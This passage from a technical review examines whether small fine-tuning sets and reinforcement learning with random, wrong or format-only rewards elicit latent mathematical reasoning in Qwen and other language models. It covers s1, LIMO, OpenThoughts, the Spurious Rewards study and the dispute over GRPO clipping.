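The evidence that content hardly matters is weaker. Training on wrong answers lowered the 66.3% score by 3.2 points, a third of the 9.6 points gained from training. Shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm. Traces with random digits also keep much of their mathematics. One that counts the unwanted cases and subtracts them still shows that method when its numbers are nonsense. When every digit was random, the average fell to 2.7%, presumably because the model learned to write random digits.

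Still, corrupted arithmetic can't have taught the model arithmetic, so the gains that remain after corruption favour the view that training elicits reasoning the model already had. Other results support this view. About half of the answers in s1's training set were wrong, and Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers without finding one that helped significantly. LIMO's finding that better solutions produce better models is also compatible with this view, because Ye and colleagues graded solutions on organisation, explanation and self-checking.

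Li and colleagues also compared training on long traces with training on the short textbook solutions in NuminaMath. The long traces raised the MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 89.2%, while the short solutions lowered it to 70.4%. The starting model wrote about 825 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 687 after training on short solutions and 15,902 after training on long traces. The 100,000 NuminaMath examples in the LIMO experiments may have done so much damage because they taught the model to write short answers.

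All this may not count as "form." In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues used the word to mean the tone and layout of an answer. Abandoning a dead end and returning to the right earlier step is closer to a skill, and a few thousand traces might teach it. One argument that little learning is involved comes from Li and colleagues, who used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters alone. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning while training fewer than 5% as many parameters, whereas earlier studies had found it much worse on tasks that require new knowledge.

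Chen and colleagues, whose work Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, reached the opposite conclusion by training only the model's output layer. This was not enough for good performance on GSM8K, so they argued that reasoning is more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what an output layer can read off directly, and that other methods get higher scores from shorter programs. The output-layer test does seem too narrow, but their reply doesn't show that the structure of long reasoning was already in the model.

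### Whether more examples keep helping

Ye and colleagues reported that a model trained on LIMO's 817 examples scored 14.5 points higher, averaged over ten tests, than one trained on the 114,000 examples in OpenThoughts. On problems from the Chinese high-school league, the LIMO model scored 75.4% and the OpenThoughts model 74.1%. On elementary-school problems, they scored 76.2% and 39.0%, while the same model scored 56.7% before training on either set. The OpenThoughts model is unlikely to lack elementary mathematics if it can solve three-quarters of the league problems. Its low elementary-school score was probably due to something about how it answered, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much skill the extra examples added.

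The OpenThoughts project's own results, on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, point towards more data. Its researchers, who include Niklas Muennighoff of the s1 team, released a series of datasets:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

The last dataset had a fifth more examples than the one before it, and the score on AIME 2025 rose by 14.6 points. The recipe also changed, so size is only part of the explanation. The researchers did not use AIME 2025 in their experiments on how to build the last dataset, so they did not tune it to that test.

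The 17,000-example set is the same collection of DeepSeek-R1 traces that Li and colleagues used to train the 32-billion-parameter model. Before training, both models solved about one AIME 2024 problem in six. Training on the traces raised the larger model's score to 56.7% but did not improve the smaller model's. On the hidden-skill reading, the larger model already had the skill and the smaller one did not. But the smaller model reached 69.0% after training on a million traces, and the most natural explanation is that those traces taught it the skill.

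Studies that varied the amount of data more carefully also found continuing gains. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on between 100 and 20,000 examples and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. LIMO's later figures fit that pattern, with accuracy on AIME 2024 rising five or six points for each doubling between 400 and 2,000 examples. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* also found that careful selection made little difference, since training sets similar and dissimilar to AIME gave much the same results.

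A logarithmic curve doesn't fully fit either view. The first few hundred examples help the most, as expected if they activate an existing ability, but there is no point at which the activation is complete. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a small set could solve about as many AIME 2024 problems as DeepSeek-R1 when given enough attempts, but its average accuracy was more than 20 points lower. Much of the benefit of further examples may therefore be greater reliability on problems the model can already solve, which could reconcile the two views. The comparison starts after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how many of those problems the model could have solved before.

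Some of the apparent benefit of more data may also come from more training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) started from pretrained checkpoints with no instruction tuning and found that repeating the same reasoning examples helped more than adding new ones. Repetition adds no new material, so this result supports the view that a small set holds most of what the model needs.

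The idea that examples merely signal a model to think longer is hard to reconcile with the results in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025). The researchers trained on each of seven growing datasets until accuracy stopped rising, and each larger dataset still improved accuracy. The last one added more solutions to about the same number of questions and raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.3% to 49.3%.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis, among them Raghavendra and Lambert, argue that if the knowledge were already in the model, a little fine-tuning should exhaust the gains, yet scores keep rising with more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the hypothesis has to specify a target score. A 151-kilobyte program took the largest Olmo3 to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Reaching 78% may therefore take little information, while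 the remaining points take a great deal. This answer preserves the hypothesis but makes it a matter of degree, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a program length below which adaptation counts as superficial. For s1 and LIMO, it implies that a thousand examples can be enough to reach 57% on AIME but far too few to reach 80%.

### Other model families and other tasks

Nearly all of these experiments used Qwen models. Li and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma2-27B and six Qwen2.5 models on the 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. Seven of the eight improved noticeably, but several gained much less than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Two of the Qwen models were base models, and at least one of them must have improved noticeably, so a model doesn't have to be instruction-tuned to benefit.

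Llama barely improved on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Before training, it had solved under 10% of them even with eight attempts at each. Gemma2 showed a similar pattern. Across the models, fine-tuning helped about as much as giving the untrained model two to 16 attempts and a checker to pick out the right answer. This favours elicitation, since training helped most where the model could already succeed some of the time, but the same pattern would appear if abler models learn more from the same training.

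Outside mathematics, the results depend on the task. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' tests, a 3,992-bit program raised the seven-billion-parameter Olmo3's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. The model had evidently learned to translate in pretraining and needed little more than a request in the right form. Following precise formatting instructions took a program of over a megabyte to reach the best scores, although the task sounds more superficial.

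*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found a much greater need for examples in software work, where tasks take many steps. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on between 316 and 100,000 examples. On SWE-bench Verified-100, a test built from real software bugs, the model solved 24.3% after 10,000 examples, 26.3% after 31,600 and 39.7% after 100,000, with no sign of levelling off. The content of the examples also mattered, since the same model solved only 9.3% after 10,000 examples from a rival dataset, the Nemotron-Terminal-Corpus. That 15-point gap is hard to explain if examples only activate an existing skill.

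## Reinforcement learning with random, wrong and format-only rewards

Worked solutions contain mathematics, so experiments like s1 and LIMO cannot fully rule out that the examples taught the model something. Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test because the model trains on its own answers and receives only questions and a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer. If the reward is unrelated to whether the answer is right and the model's test score still rises, the reward can't have taught it any mathematics.

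In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model with extra training in mathematics. They published the paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the same year.

### Five rewards

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition-style problems with answers. At each step the model answered 64 questions 16 times each. A program gave each of the 1,024 answers a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then compared the 16 answers to each question with one another and updated the model's parameters eight times. A run took about a day on eight GPUs. Shao and colleagues changed only the reward from run to run.

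The standard ground-truth reward gives 1 to an answer that matches the key. For the majority-vote reward, the untrained model attempted every training question 64 times, and its most common answer replaced the key, whether or not it was right. The incorrect reward used the same majority answers but kept only the questions on which they were wrong. It gave 1 for matching the wrong answer, so a right answer always received 0. The format reward gave 1 to any answer with something inside "boxed", the typesetting command in which the model's default prompt asks it to put its result. The random reward gave each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability.

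| Reward | MATH-500 after 300 steps (49.4% before) | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% (+29.1) | +15.3 | clearly the largest |
| Majority vote | 76.5% (+27.1) | – | between −0.4 and +4.5 |
| Incorrect | 73.5% (+24.1) | +10.2 | between −0.4 and +4.5 |
| Random | 70.8% (+21.4) | +10.2 | between −0.4 and +4.5 |
| Format | 63.2% (+13.8) | +10.3 | between −0.4 and +4.5 |

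Chance can shift a MATH-500 score by about two points in either direction, so even the smallest of these gains is larger than chance would explain. Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that rewards for correct answers did. Shao and colleagues also report large improvements on the AMC, an easier contest that qualifies students for AIME, but the gains they give for the format, incorrect and random rewards are identical to the MATH-500 gains, which looks like a copying error.

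The results were very different on AIME 2025, whose problems were too new to be in any of the models' training data. Ground-truth rewards kept a clear advantage there, while the gains from the other rewards mostly vanished. Shao and colleagues suggest that these problems are further from what the model learned in pretraining, so a spurious reward had less to bring out. Another possible explanation is that the model had already been trained on some of the older problems.

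The size of a gain also depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the model scored 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with the random reward. By step 300 the order had reversed, as the format-trained model had lost eight points and the randomly rewarded one had gained six. The first public figures also differ from those in the June paper. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post by the co-author Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, reported gains of 19.8 points for format, 15.8 for random and 24.6 for ground truth. Shao and colleagues described the gains at the time as 15 to 20 points or more from every spurious reward. The format reward's gain in the June paper was 13.8 points, which is below that range.

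Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family, also improved with all five rewards, but the random reward produced no improvement in the first 100 steps and added only 4.9 points on the AMC.

### How a wrong or random reward can help

The incorrect reward carries a good deal of information, even though it might seem to train the model to be wrong. Shao and colleagues point out that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces working that is mostly correct. A response can match a label only if the program can extract a final result from it, so the incorrect reward also partly rewards format. The labels are the untrained model's own most common answers, so a response that follows the model's usual method to the end will often match, while one that rambles or breaks off rarely will.

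None of this applies to the random reward, which is independent of what the model writes. Nor does it work because most of the rewarded answers are right. GRPO scores answers relative to each other, and if most of the rewarded answers are right, so are most of the unrewarded ones, which it makes less likely.

Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of rewarding an answer. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually raised the MATH-500 score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one answer per step earned a reward. At zero, every answer scored the same, so the formula produced no change.

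Shao and colleagues' explanation is that clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, favours whatever the model already tends to write. This can raise a score only if those tendencies help the model answer correctly, so the researchers looked for a tendency that does this.

### Code reasoning

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in the middle of a solution. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it sets up the formula, writes a short program, and gives the program's output as 10.816653826391969. The model predicted this output one token at a time, without running the program, and the first 16 of the 17 digits are correct. It then gives the exact answer, 3√13.

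The predictions are sometimes wrong. For a program that converts 999 to base six, the model wrote 4323 instead of 4343. When Shao and colleagues changed the number to 1000, 998 or 100, it used similar code and got the right result. But when they reworded the question to ask how to express 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model solved it in ordinary prose, without code. Whether it writes code seems to depend more on the question's wording than on the mathematics. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model saw many code-assisted solutions in pretraining. Interconnects suggests that Qwen's developers trained on questions nearly identical to the test questions but with different numbers.

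Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, while prose answers were correct 28.0% of the time. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for prose, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) During training with the majority-vote, format and incorrect rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With the random reward it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards it also rose quickly, but then fell as the model's prose answers improved. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real from the correct rewards.

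The simplest explanation for the gain is therefore that training moved the model from its worse method, prose, to its better one, code. To see how much of the gain this explains, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by which method the model used before training and after 150 steps. On average over the five rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

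That average covers a wide range. Converting the paper's percentages into numbers of problems gives this breakdown:

| Reward | Extra problems solved after 150 steps | Prose, then code | Code both times | Code, then prose | Prose both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 144 | 36 | 14 | 32 | 62 |
| Majority vote | 135 | 68 | 24 | 14 | 29 |
| Incorrect | 121 | 71 | 28 | 4 | 18 |
| Format | 110 | 83 | 21 | −2 | 8 |
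| Random | 78 | 64 | −9 | 7 | 16 |

With the random reward, switches from prose to code account for 82% of the gain. On problems that the model answered with code both before and after training, its accuracy fell slightly. This would be expected if a random reward makes a habit more common without making the model better at it. With ground-truth rewards, switches to code account for only a quarter of the gain, and the largest part comes from problems that the model answered in prose both times.

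The last column is evidence against the view that code explains all of the improvement. On the 33 problems that the randomly rewarded model answered in prose both before and after training, it got 15 right before and 31 after, and code can't have helped with those. They were probably easier than the problems on which the model changed its method, since it had solved 45% of them before training, compared with 24% of the others, but the increase from 15 to 31 still needs an explanation.

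Some of the advantage of code may come from avoiding repetition. Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat the same text until they reach the length limit, but they do so less often when they answer with code, and those answers usually finish. Shao and colleagues tried a reward that gave 0 to any answer in which some string of text occurred more than ten times and 1 to all others. It raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models.

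### Forcing code and forbidding it

To test whether writing code helps produce right answers or is only correlated with them, Shao and colleagues first made the models begin every answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 36.2% to 60.4%. This is some of the best evidence of latent capability in the paper, because the models improved without further training and the added sentence contains no mathematics.

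In another experiment, they trained the model with a reward of 1 for any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of its answers contained code, and the gains were at least as large as those from the opening sentence. Neither method helped most of the other models, which do not write useful code.

Then they tried to take the habit away. They combined each of three rewards with a ban, so that an answer earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python":

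- With the ban, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B at all.
- The incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as it had without the ban, but its gains on the AMC and AIME were smaller.
- Ground truth still produced gains.

The format reward seems to have worked through code. The incorrect reward improved the MATH-500 score even without code. Shao and colleagues suppose that it also brought out other useful habits, such as not repeating text, but they didn't test this by banning those habits along with code. The evidence on the random reward is less direct, because adding a ban on Python would tell the model something about its answers, and the reward would no longer be random. The evidence is limited to the breakdown by switches and the fact that code became more common as the score rose.

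The evidence from the intervention with the opening sentence is also weakened by how much this model's score changes with the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that a block of Latin placeholder text in the prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, nearly as much as the random reward did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute the 49.4% starting score. The sentence about Python may therefore have helped partly by making up for a bad prompt.

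### Training on one problem

A few weeks before the random-reward results, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the rewards correct but trained on a single problem. They copied the problem to fill each batch, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per step. Two of them, Yiping Wang and Simon Du, also worked on *Spurious Rewards*.

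Their main example asks for the speed of the wind on a sail. The pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and solving the problem requires finding the cube root of 2048, about 12.7. Before training, the model already answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of 128 attempts. The dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, and the model gave it in 6% of attempts.

Training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 79.2% with one problem and to 78.6% with the larger set. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the 7B model scored slightly higher with the larger set (42.8%) than with one problem (40.2%). Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B model with slightly different settings and measured a gain of 26.0 points on MATH-500.

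Wang and colleagues chose these examples by training the model on all 1,209 problems, ranking the problems by how much the model's success on each varied during that training, and testing a selection. The choice did not matter much, because nearly every problem they tried raised the score on MATH-500 by at least 28 points. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong label (18 points) and one that was too hard (9 points). The model almost never earned a reward on either.

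They also reported the score of whichever saved checkpoint did best on the tests. Mao and colleagues' proof that random rewards carry no information assumes that the answer key is not used this way. Choosing the best of up to a hundred checkpoints can raise the reported score by a few points through luck, but not by 37.

Several further experiments on the 1.5B model show how little of the gain depends on the problem or its answer:

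| What the researchers changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 36.0% |
| Put the sail problem, with the model's own solution, in the prompt, no training | 59.0% |
| Trained with no reward, only a term that makes outputs more varied, 20 steps | 63.4% |
| Trained on the sail problem, rewarding the wrong answer "4" | 57.0% |
| Trained on the sail problem, rewarding a seven-digit number that the model never guesses | 64.4% |
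| Trained on 1,209 problems, rewarding any boxed result | 65.0% |
| Trained on the sail problem, rewarding 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Trained on the sail problem, rewarding 12.8 | 74.8% |

(For the runs with different labels, the scores are from the best checkpoint on MATH-500 alone.)

These runs support what Shao and colleagues supposed about incorrect labels. A nearly right answer worked as well as a label as the right one. A plainly wrong answer that the model could learn to give was worse than one it could never give, presumably because the model learns bad working to reach "4". Wang and colleagues also gave random wrong labels to 60% of the 1,209 problems, and the score fell only from 73.6% to 71.8%. With 90% wrong, it was 67.8%.

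The table also shows that a reward that ignores correctness produced about three-quarters of the gain. Much of the gain came very early, with the score rising from 36.0% to 69.8% in the first 60 steps of training on the sail problem. Over the same steps, the share of answers with a boxed result rose from about 60% to 97%. The score rose by only four points over the next 1,800 steps. The early rise looks like the burst of format learning that Donoway and colleagues warn about.

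But the untrained model failed to reach the right result in most of its answers, boxed or not. Wang and colleagues had another language model, QwQ-32B, check whether each answer contained the right result anywhere. It put the score at 35.8% before training and 74.6% at the end, almost the same as the automatic checker. Repetition is again a likely cause of the failures. Wang and colleagues found it in about 40% of the 1.5B model's MATH-500 answers and about 20% of the 7B model's, compared with 2% for one of Meta's Llama models.

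With the sail problem and a solution in its prompt, and no training, the 7B model scored 75.4% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning on the same problem gave a score less than four points higher. The gap was larger on the harder problems of AIME 2024, where the model scored 15.8% with the prompt and 23.8% after training.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one-example reinforcement learning raised Qwen's 1.5B base model to 73.6% on MATH-500, about the same as the 73.4% that the developers' instruction-tuned version scores without this training. The same training added only 1.2 points to the instruction-tuned version, and training on all 1,209 problems added 2.2. Shao and colleagues likewise found almost no gain from any reward, including ground truth, on the instruction-tuned 7B model, and they suggest that its earlier reinforcement learning had already brought out what their method could.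 On this evidence, the large gains reflect how badly a base model answers questions by default more than they reflect untapped reasoning ability.

The model was already solving the sail problem nearly every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps, with a small average gain of 3.4 points across the six tests. By step 1,860, its answers to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with a jumble of words in several languages, while its answers to test problems were still readable and 74% were right. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the term rewarding variety keeps the model trying new ways of answering, and that training on the one problem penalises those that break its mathematics. They leave a rigorous explanation for later work.

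The gains also extended beyond mathematics. After training on a geometry problem, the 1.5B model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 48.0% to 55.8%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one. As with LIMO's gain on GPQA, the improvement must come from better use of what the model knew or from better answering habits. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason is "already buried in the base model".

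### How the team's reading changed

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues similarly wrote in their abstract that, since the rewards carried no useful signal, training "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining". They left the mechanism to future work, but presented the results as further evidence that reinforcement learning, at the scale of open research projects, triggers latent abilities and doesn't teach new ones. In his newsletter, Lambert called the findings strong support for the "Elicitation Theory of post-training". But he limited this to small academic experiments and expected the far larger training runs at leading companies to teach models new behaviour.

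The February 2026 abstract of *Spurious Rewards* no longer has the sentence about surfacing representations. Shao and colleagues now name clipping as the mechanism and code reasoning as a case study, and end by warning that a Qwen model can gain many points from random rewards without any "genuine capability improvements". According to the summary for general readers on the paper's conference page, making a helpful pattern more common can raise benchmark scores without teaching the model new reasoning skills.

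These readings are less opposed than they sound. The 2026 abstract still opens by saying that spurious rewards can "elicit strong mathematical reasoning", and eliciting a skill that a model already has does not make it more capable. Both abstracts also report the same gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. But the 2025 version suggests that base models can reason much better than they seem to, while the 2026 version says that a gain on one model family is poor evidence for a training method.

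The 2026 wording could also be true if the score rose and the model's mathematics did not improve at all. Someone who thinks the model retrieved memorised answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* does, could therefore accept the 2026 sentence and reject the 2025 one. The code-reasoning experiments favour the view that the mathematics did improve, because a model that predicts a program's output for numbers that were not in the test question is doing some mathematics. The near-absence of gains on AIME 2025 counts against that view, or at least against a large reserve of skill that would help with new and harder problems.

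The team recommends testing a reward on several model families and running a spurious reward beside it as a control. The control shows how large a gain is possible without any information about the answers. Subtracting its score doesn't measure how much that information contributed, because the two models can reach their scores in different ways. The model trained on ground-truth rewards scored 7.7 points higher on MATH-500 than the randomly rewarded one, but after 150 steps it was using code in 47% of its answers, compared with 82% for the randomly rewarded model.

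## How a reward that carries no information can change a model

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, although such rewards cannot favour good mathematics. Either GRPO turns them into a consistent push on the model, or the model drifted and some runs were lucky. Two teams that ran nearly the same experiment reached opposite conclusions about which explanation is right, and their disagreement depends on the details of GRPO's formula.

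### What GRPO maximises

The score that GRPO gives each answer within its group (its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation) is called the answer's advantage, Aᵢ. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = average over questions of (1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ]

Here G is the number of answers per question, i numbers the answers, and t numbers the tokens within an answer. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, so a ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely. The clipping limit ε is usually 0.2. With that limit, the clip function raises ratios below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers ratios above 1.2 to 1.2. The min function takes the smaller of the two products.

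Suppose an answer has an advantage of +1. Raising a token's ratio from 1.0 to 1.2 increases J, but raising it further gains nothing because the clipped product stays at 1.2. If the advantage is −1, lowering the ratio below 0.8 gains nothing. But if the ratio of a token in a penalised answer has risen to 1.3, the smaller product is −1.3, not −1.2, so training still pushes the ratio down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move a ratio past the limit in the intended direction, but keeps the incentive to reverse a move in the wrong direction.

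Clipping has no effect when the model has just written its answers, because every ratio is then exactly 1. It matters only because training keeps using those answers after the model has been updated. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, each step made eight updates, each using 128 of the step's answers, so the ratios could move away from 1 after the first update.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a version of the formula that also divides each answer's sum by its number of tokens and subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The teams in the clipping dispute set that penalty to zero, so clipping is the only part of the formula that explicitly limits how much the model changes.

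### Why coin tosses cancel on average

If a group of four answers receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely.

If a coin toss decided each reward, the opposite pattern, 0, 1, 1, 0, was just as likely, and it would have given advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. Every pattern has an equally likely opposite that reverses the sign of each advantage, and when all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. The advantage of each answer therefore averages zero over all possible tosses.

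Each answer's expected advantage is also zero when a biased coin decides the rewards, whether the chance of a reward is 0.7 or 0.001. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and if the rewards do not depend on what the answers contain, every answer has the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero.

Gupta and Joshi give a more general rule for faulty checkers. If a checker wrongly rewards a fraction *a* of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fraction *b* of good ones, the useful signal shrinks by the factor 1 − *a* − *b*. A checker that errs 20% of the time in each direction leaves 60% of the signal. A coin toss errs half the time in each direction and leaves no signal, so in theory the model will drift.

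Random rewards can change the model even though their average effect is zero, because each training step uses one set of random rewards, not the average. A single reward can also have a strong effect, even when rewards are rare. When the chance of a reward is 0.001, a rewarded answer is usually the only one rewarded in its group of 16. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation then gives that answer an advantage of almost +4 and each of the others about −0.26.

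### Clipping as a bias towards likely tokens

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, which keeps the effects of random rewards from fully cancelling. When the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2, the pushes from rewarded and penalised answers cancel. Above 1.2, rewarded answers no longer push the probability up, but penalised answers still push it down, so the net push is downwards. Below 0.8, the net push is upwards.

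On its own, this effect only pulls tokens' probabilities back towards their starting values. The bias comes from the width of the allowed range, which is proportional to a token's starting probability. With a limit of 0.2, a token at probability 0.8 can gain up to 0.16, while one at 0.1 can gain only 0.02. Shao and colleagues conclude that unlikely tokens reach the point where they are pulled down sooner, so probability concentrates on what the model already tends to write.

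The range is equally wide in the other direction, however, so the token at 0.8 can also lose 0.16 before clipping pulls it back. The symmetry breaks for tokens with high probabilities because no probability can exceed 1. In Shao and colleagues' example, a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can only pull it up, when its probability falls below 0.68. Clipping can also only pull up other tokens that start above about 0.83. A token at 0.02 has reachable limits on both sides, at 0.016 and 0.024.

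The derivation averages over the coin tosses while holding the updated model fixed, but by the second update the model has already changed in response to those tosses. Tokens above the upper limit will then mostly be in rewarded answers, and tokens below the lower limit will mostly be in penalised ones. For these tokens, clipping only stops the update from moving their probabilities further in the same direction, so it would mainly limit the size of the change. Experiments are needed to measure how much bias remains.

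Shao and colleagues tested their account by removing clipping in three ways: deleting it from the formula, enlarging the update to cover all 1,024 answers, or having the model write only 128 answers per step. The last two methods leave one update per batch of answers, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. In a comparison of about 650 steps, only the run with clipping gained the 21 points and wrote more code. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answers also rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as their account predicts.

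Shao and colleagues then repeated the comparison with several random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a run's random choices). With clipping, the gains were consistent. With one update per batch, the scores stayed roughly where they started, but these runs had only an eighth as many updates, so they may have had less opportunity to change. Removing clipping from the formula is a fairer test because it keeps all eight updates. Those runs did not improve on average, but they varied wildly and some reached high scores. The researchers leave the reason to future work and acknowledge that factors other than clipping may contribute.

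### Algorithms that stay flat

In their 2025 post *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute the same gains to a fault in the algorithm. If rewards are random, every model has the same expected reward, so the true gradient (the direction in which a small parameter change would most increase expected reward) is exactly zero. An algorithm that follows this gradient should produce a flat curve when averaged over seeds. They used random rewards to test which algorithms do.

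RLOO, one of the four algorithms they compared, scores each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become scores of +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and +0.67. The pattern is the same as in GRPO, but RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation and has no ratio to clip. REBEL works on pairs of answers and fits the model so that the change in their relative probability matches the difference in their rewards. The other two, GRPO and the older PPO, use clipping.

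On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLOO and REBEL left the score flat under random rewards and raised it only when the rewards were correct. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably under random rewards, with GRPO improving the model on one seed and making it worse on another.

To show that the effect has nothing to do with reasoning, Oertell and colleagues also ran GRPO on a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two levers. Both levers gave the same average reward. REINFORCE, the textbook policy-gradient method, did not favour either lever, but GRPO drifted towards the one the program was more likely to choose at the start. Shao and colleagues describe the same tendency, but the bandit involves no pretraining, code or test problems that a model could have memorised.

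The bandit supports the idea that GRPO favours likely choices, but not that the gains are dependable. It also doesn't identify the cause, since GRPO differs from REINFORCE in more than one way. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot be the whole cause, because the expected advantage is zero with or without it. Reusing the same answers for several updates is a more plausible cause. Consistent with that, Shao and colleagues' runs with one update per batch were also flat.

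Another toy model gave a different result from the bandit. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, simulated GRPO on problems where each problem's most common answer had a fixed chance of being correct, and coin-toss rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.003. The simulation is too simple to include habits such as writing code, so it is weak evidence about real models.

### How often clipping acts

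A third group, Peter Chen and colleagues, rejects clipping as the source of the gains. Their paper *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) reports that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, and never more than 0.2%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on random rewards.

Chen and colleagues split the training objective into a raw term, which GRPO would maximise without clipping, and the correction that clipping makes at the upper limit. Their theorem implies that, with the settings used in the training runs, the average size of the raw term is at least 17 times that of the correction. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

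Comparing these sizes doesn't decide the matter, because both figures are averages that ignore direction. Under random rewards, the raw term points in a different direction at each update, so its pushes largely cancel and their total after n updates grows like √n. The total from a small push that always points the same way grows like n. If the raw term were exactly 17 times as large as the correction and the correction were perfectly consistent, the correction's total would catch up after about 290 updates, and a 300-step run contains 2,400. If the true ratio were 100, catching up would take 10,000 updates. Nobody has shown how consistent the correction is.

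The figure of 17 also depends on the assumption that no token has a probability below one in a million. Lowering that floor to one in ten million makes the theorem's lower bound negative and therefore uninformative. Language models give many tokens in their vocabulary probabilities far below either floor.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. They copied Shao and colleagues' settings, apart from the prompt, and trained several times each with and without clipping. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. They also did six runs at each of two stricter clipping limits, 0.15 and 0.1. At each limit, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended at about 70%, close to the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues report for random rewards. When they halved the group size to eight, most runs still improved but were less stable.

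### What clipping does to entropy

Chen and colleagues do think that clipping changes the model, but by way of its entropy. Entropy measures how varied a model's output is:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible output and the sum covers all of them. A choice between two options at 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, and one at 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Low entropy means that the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

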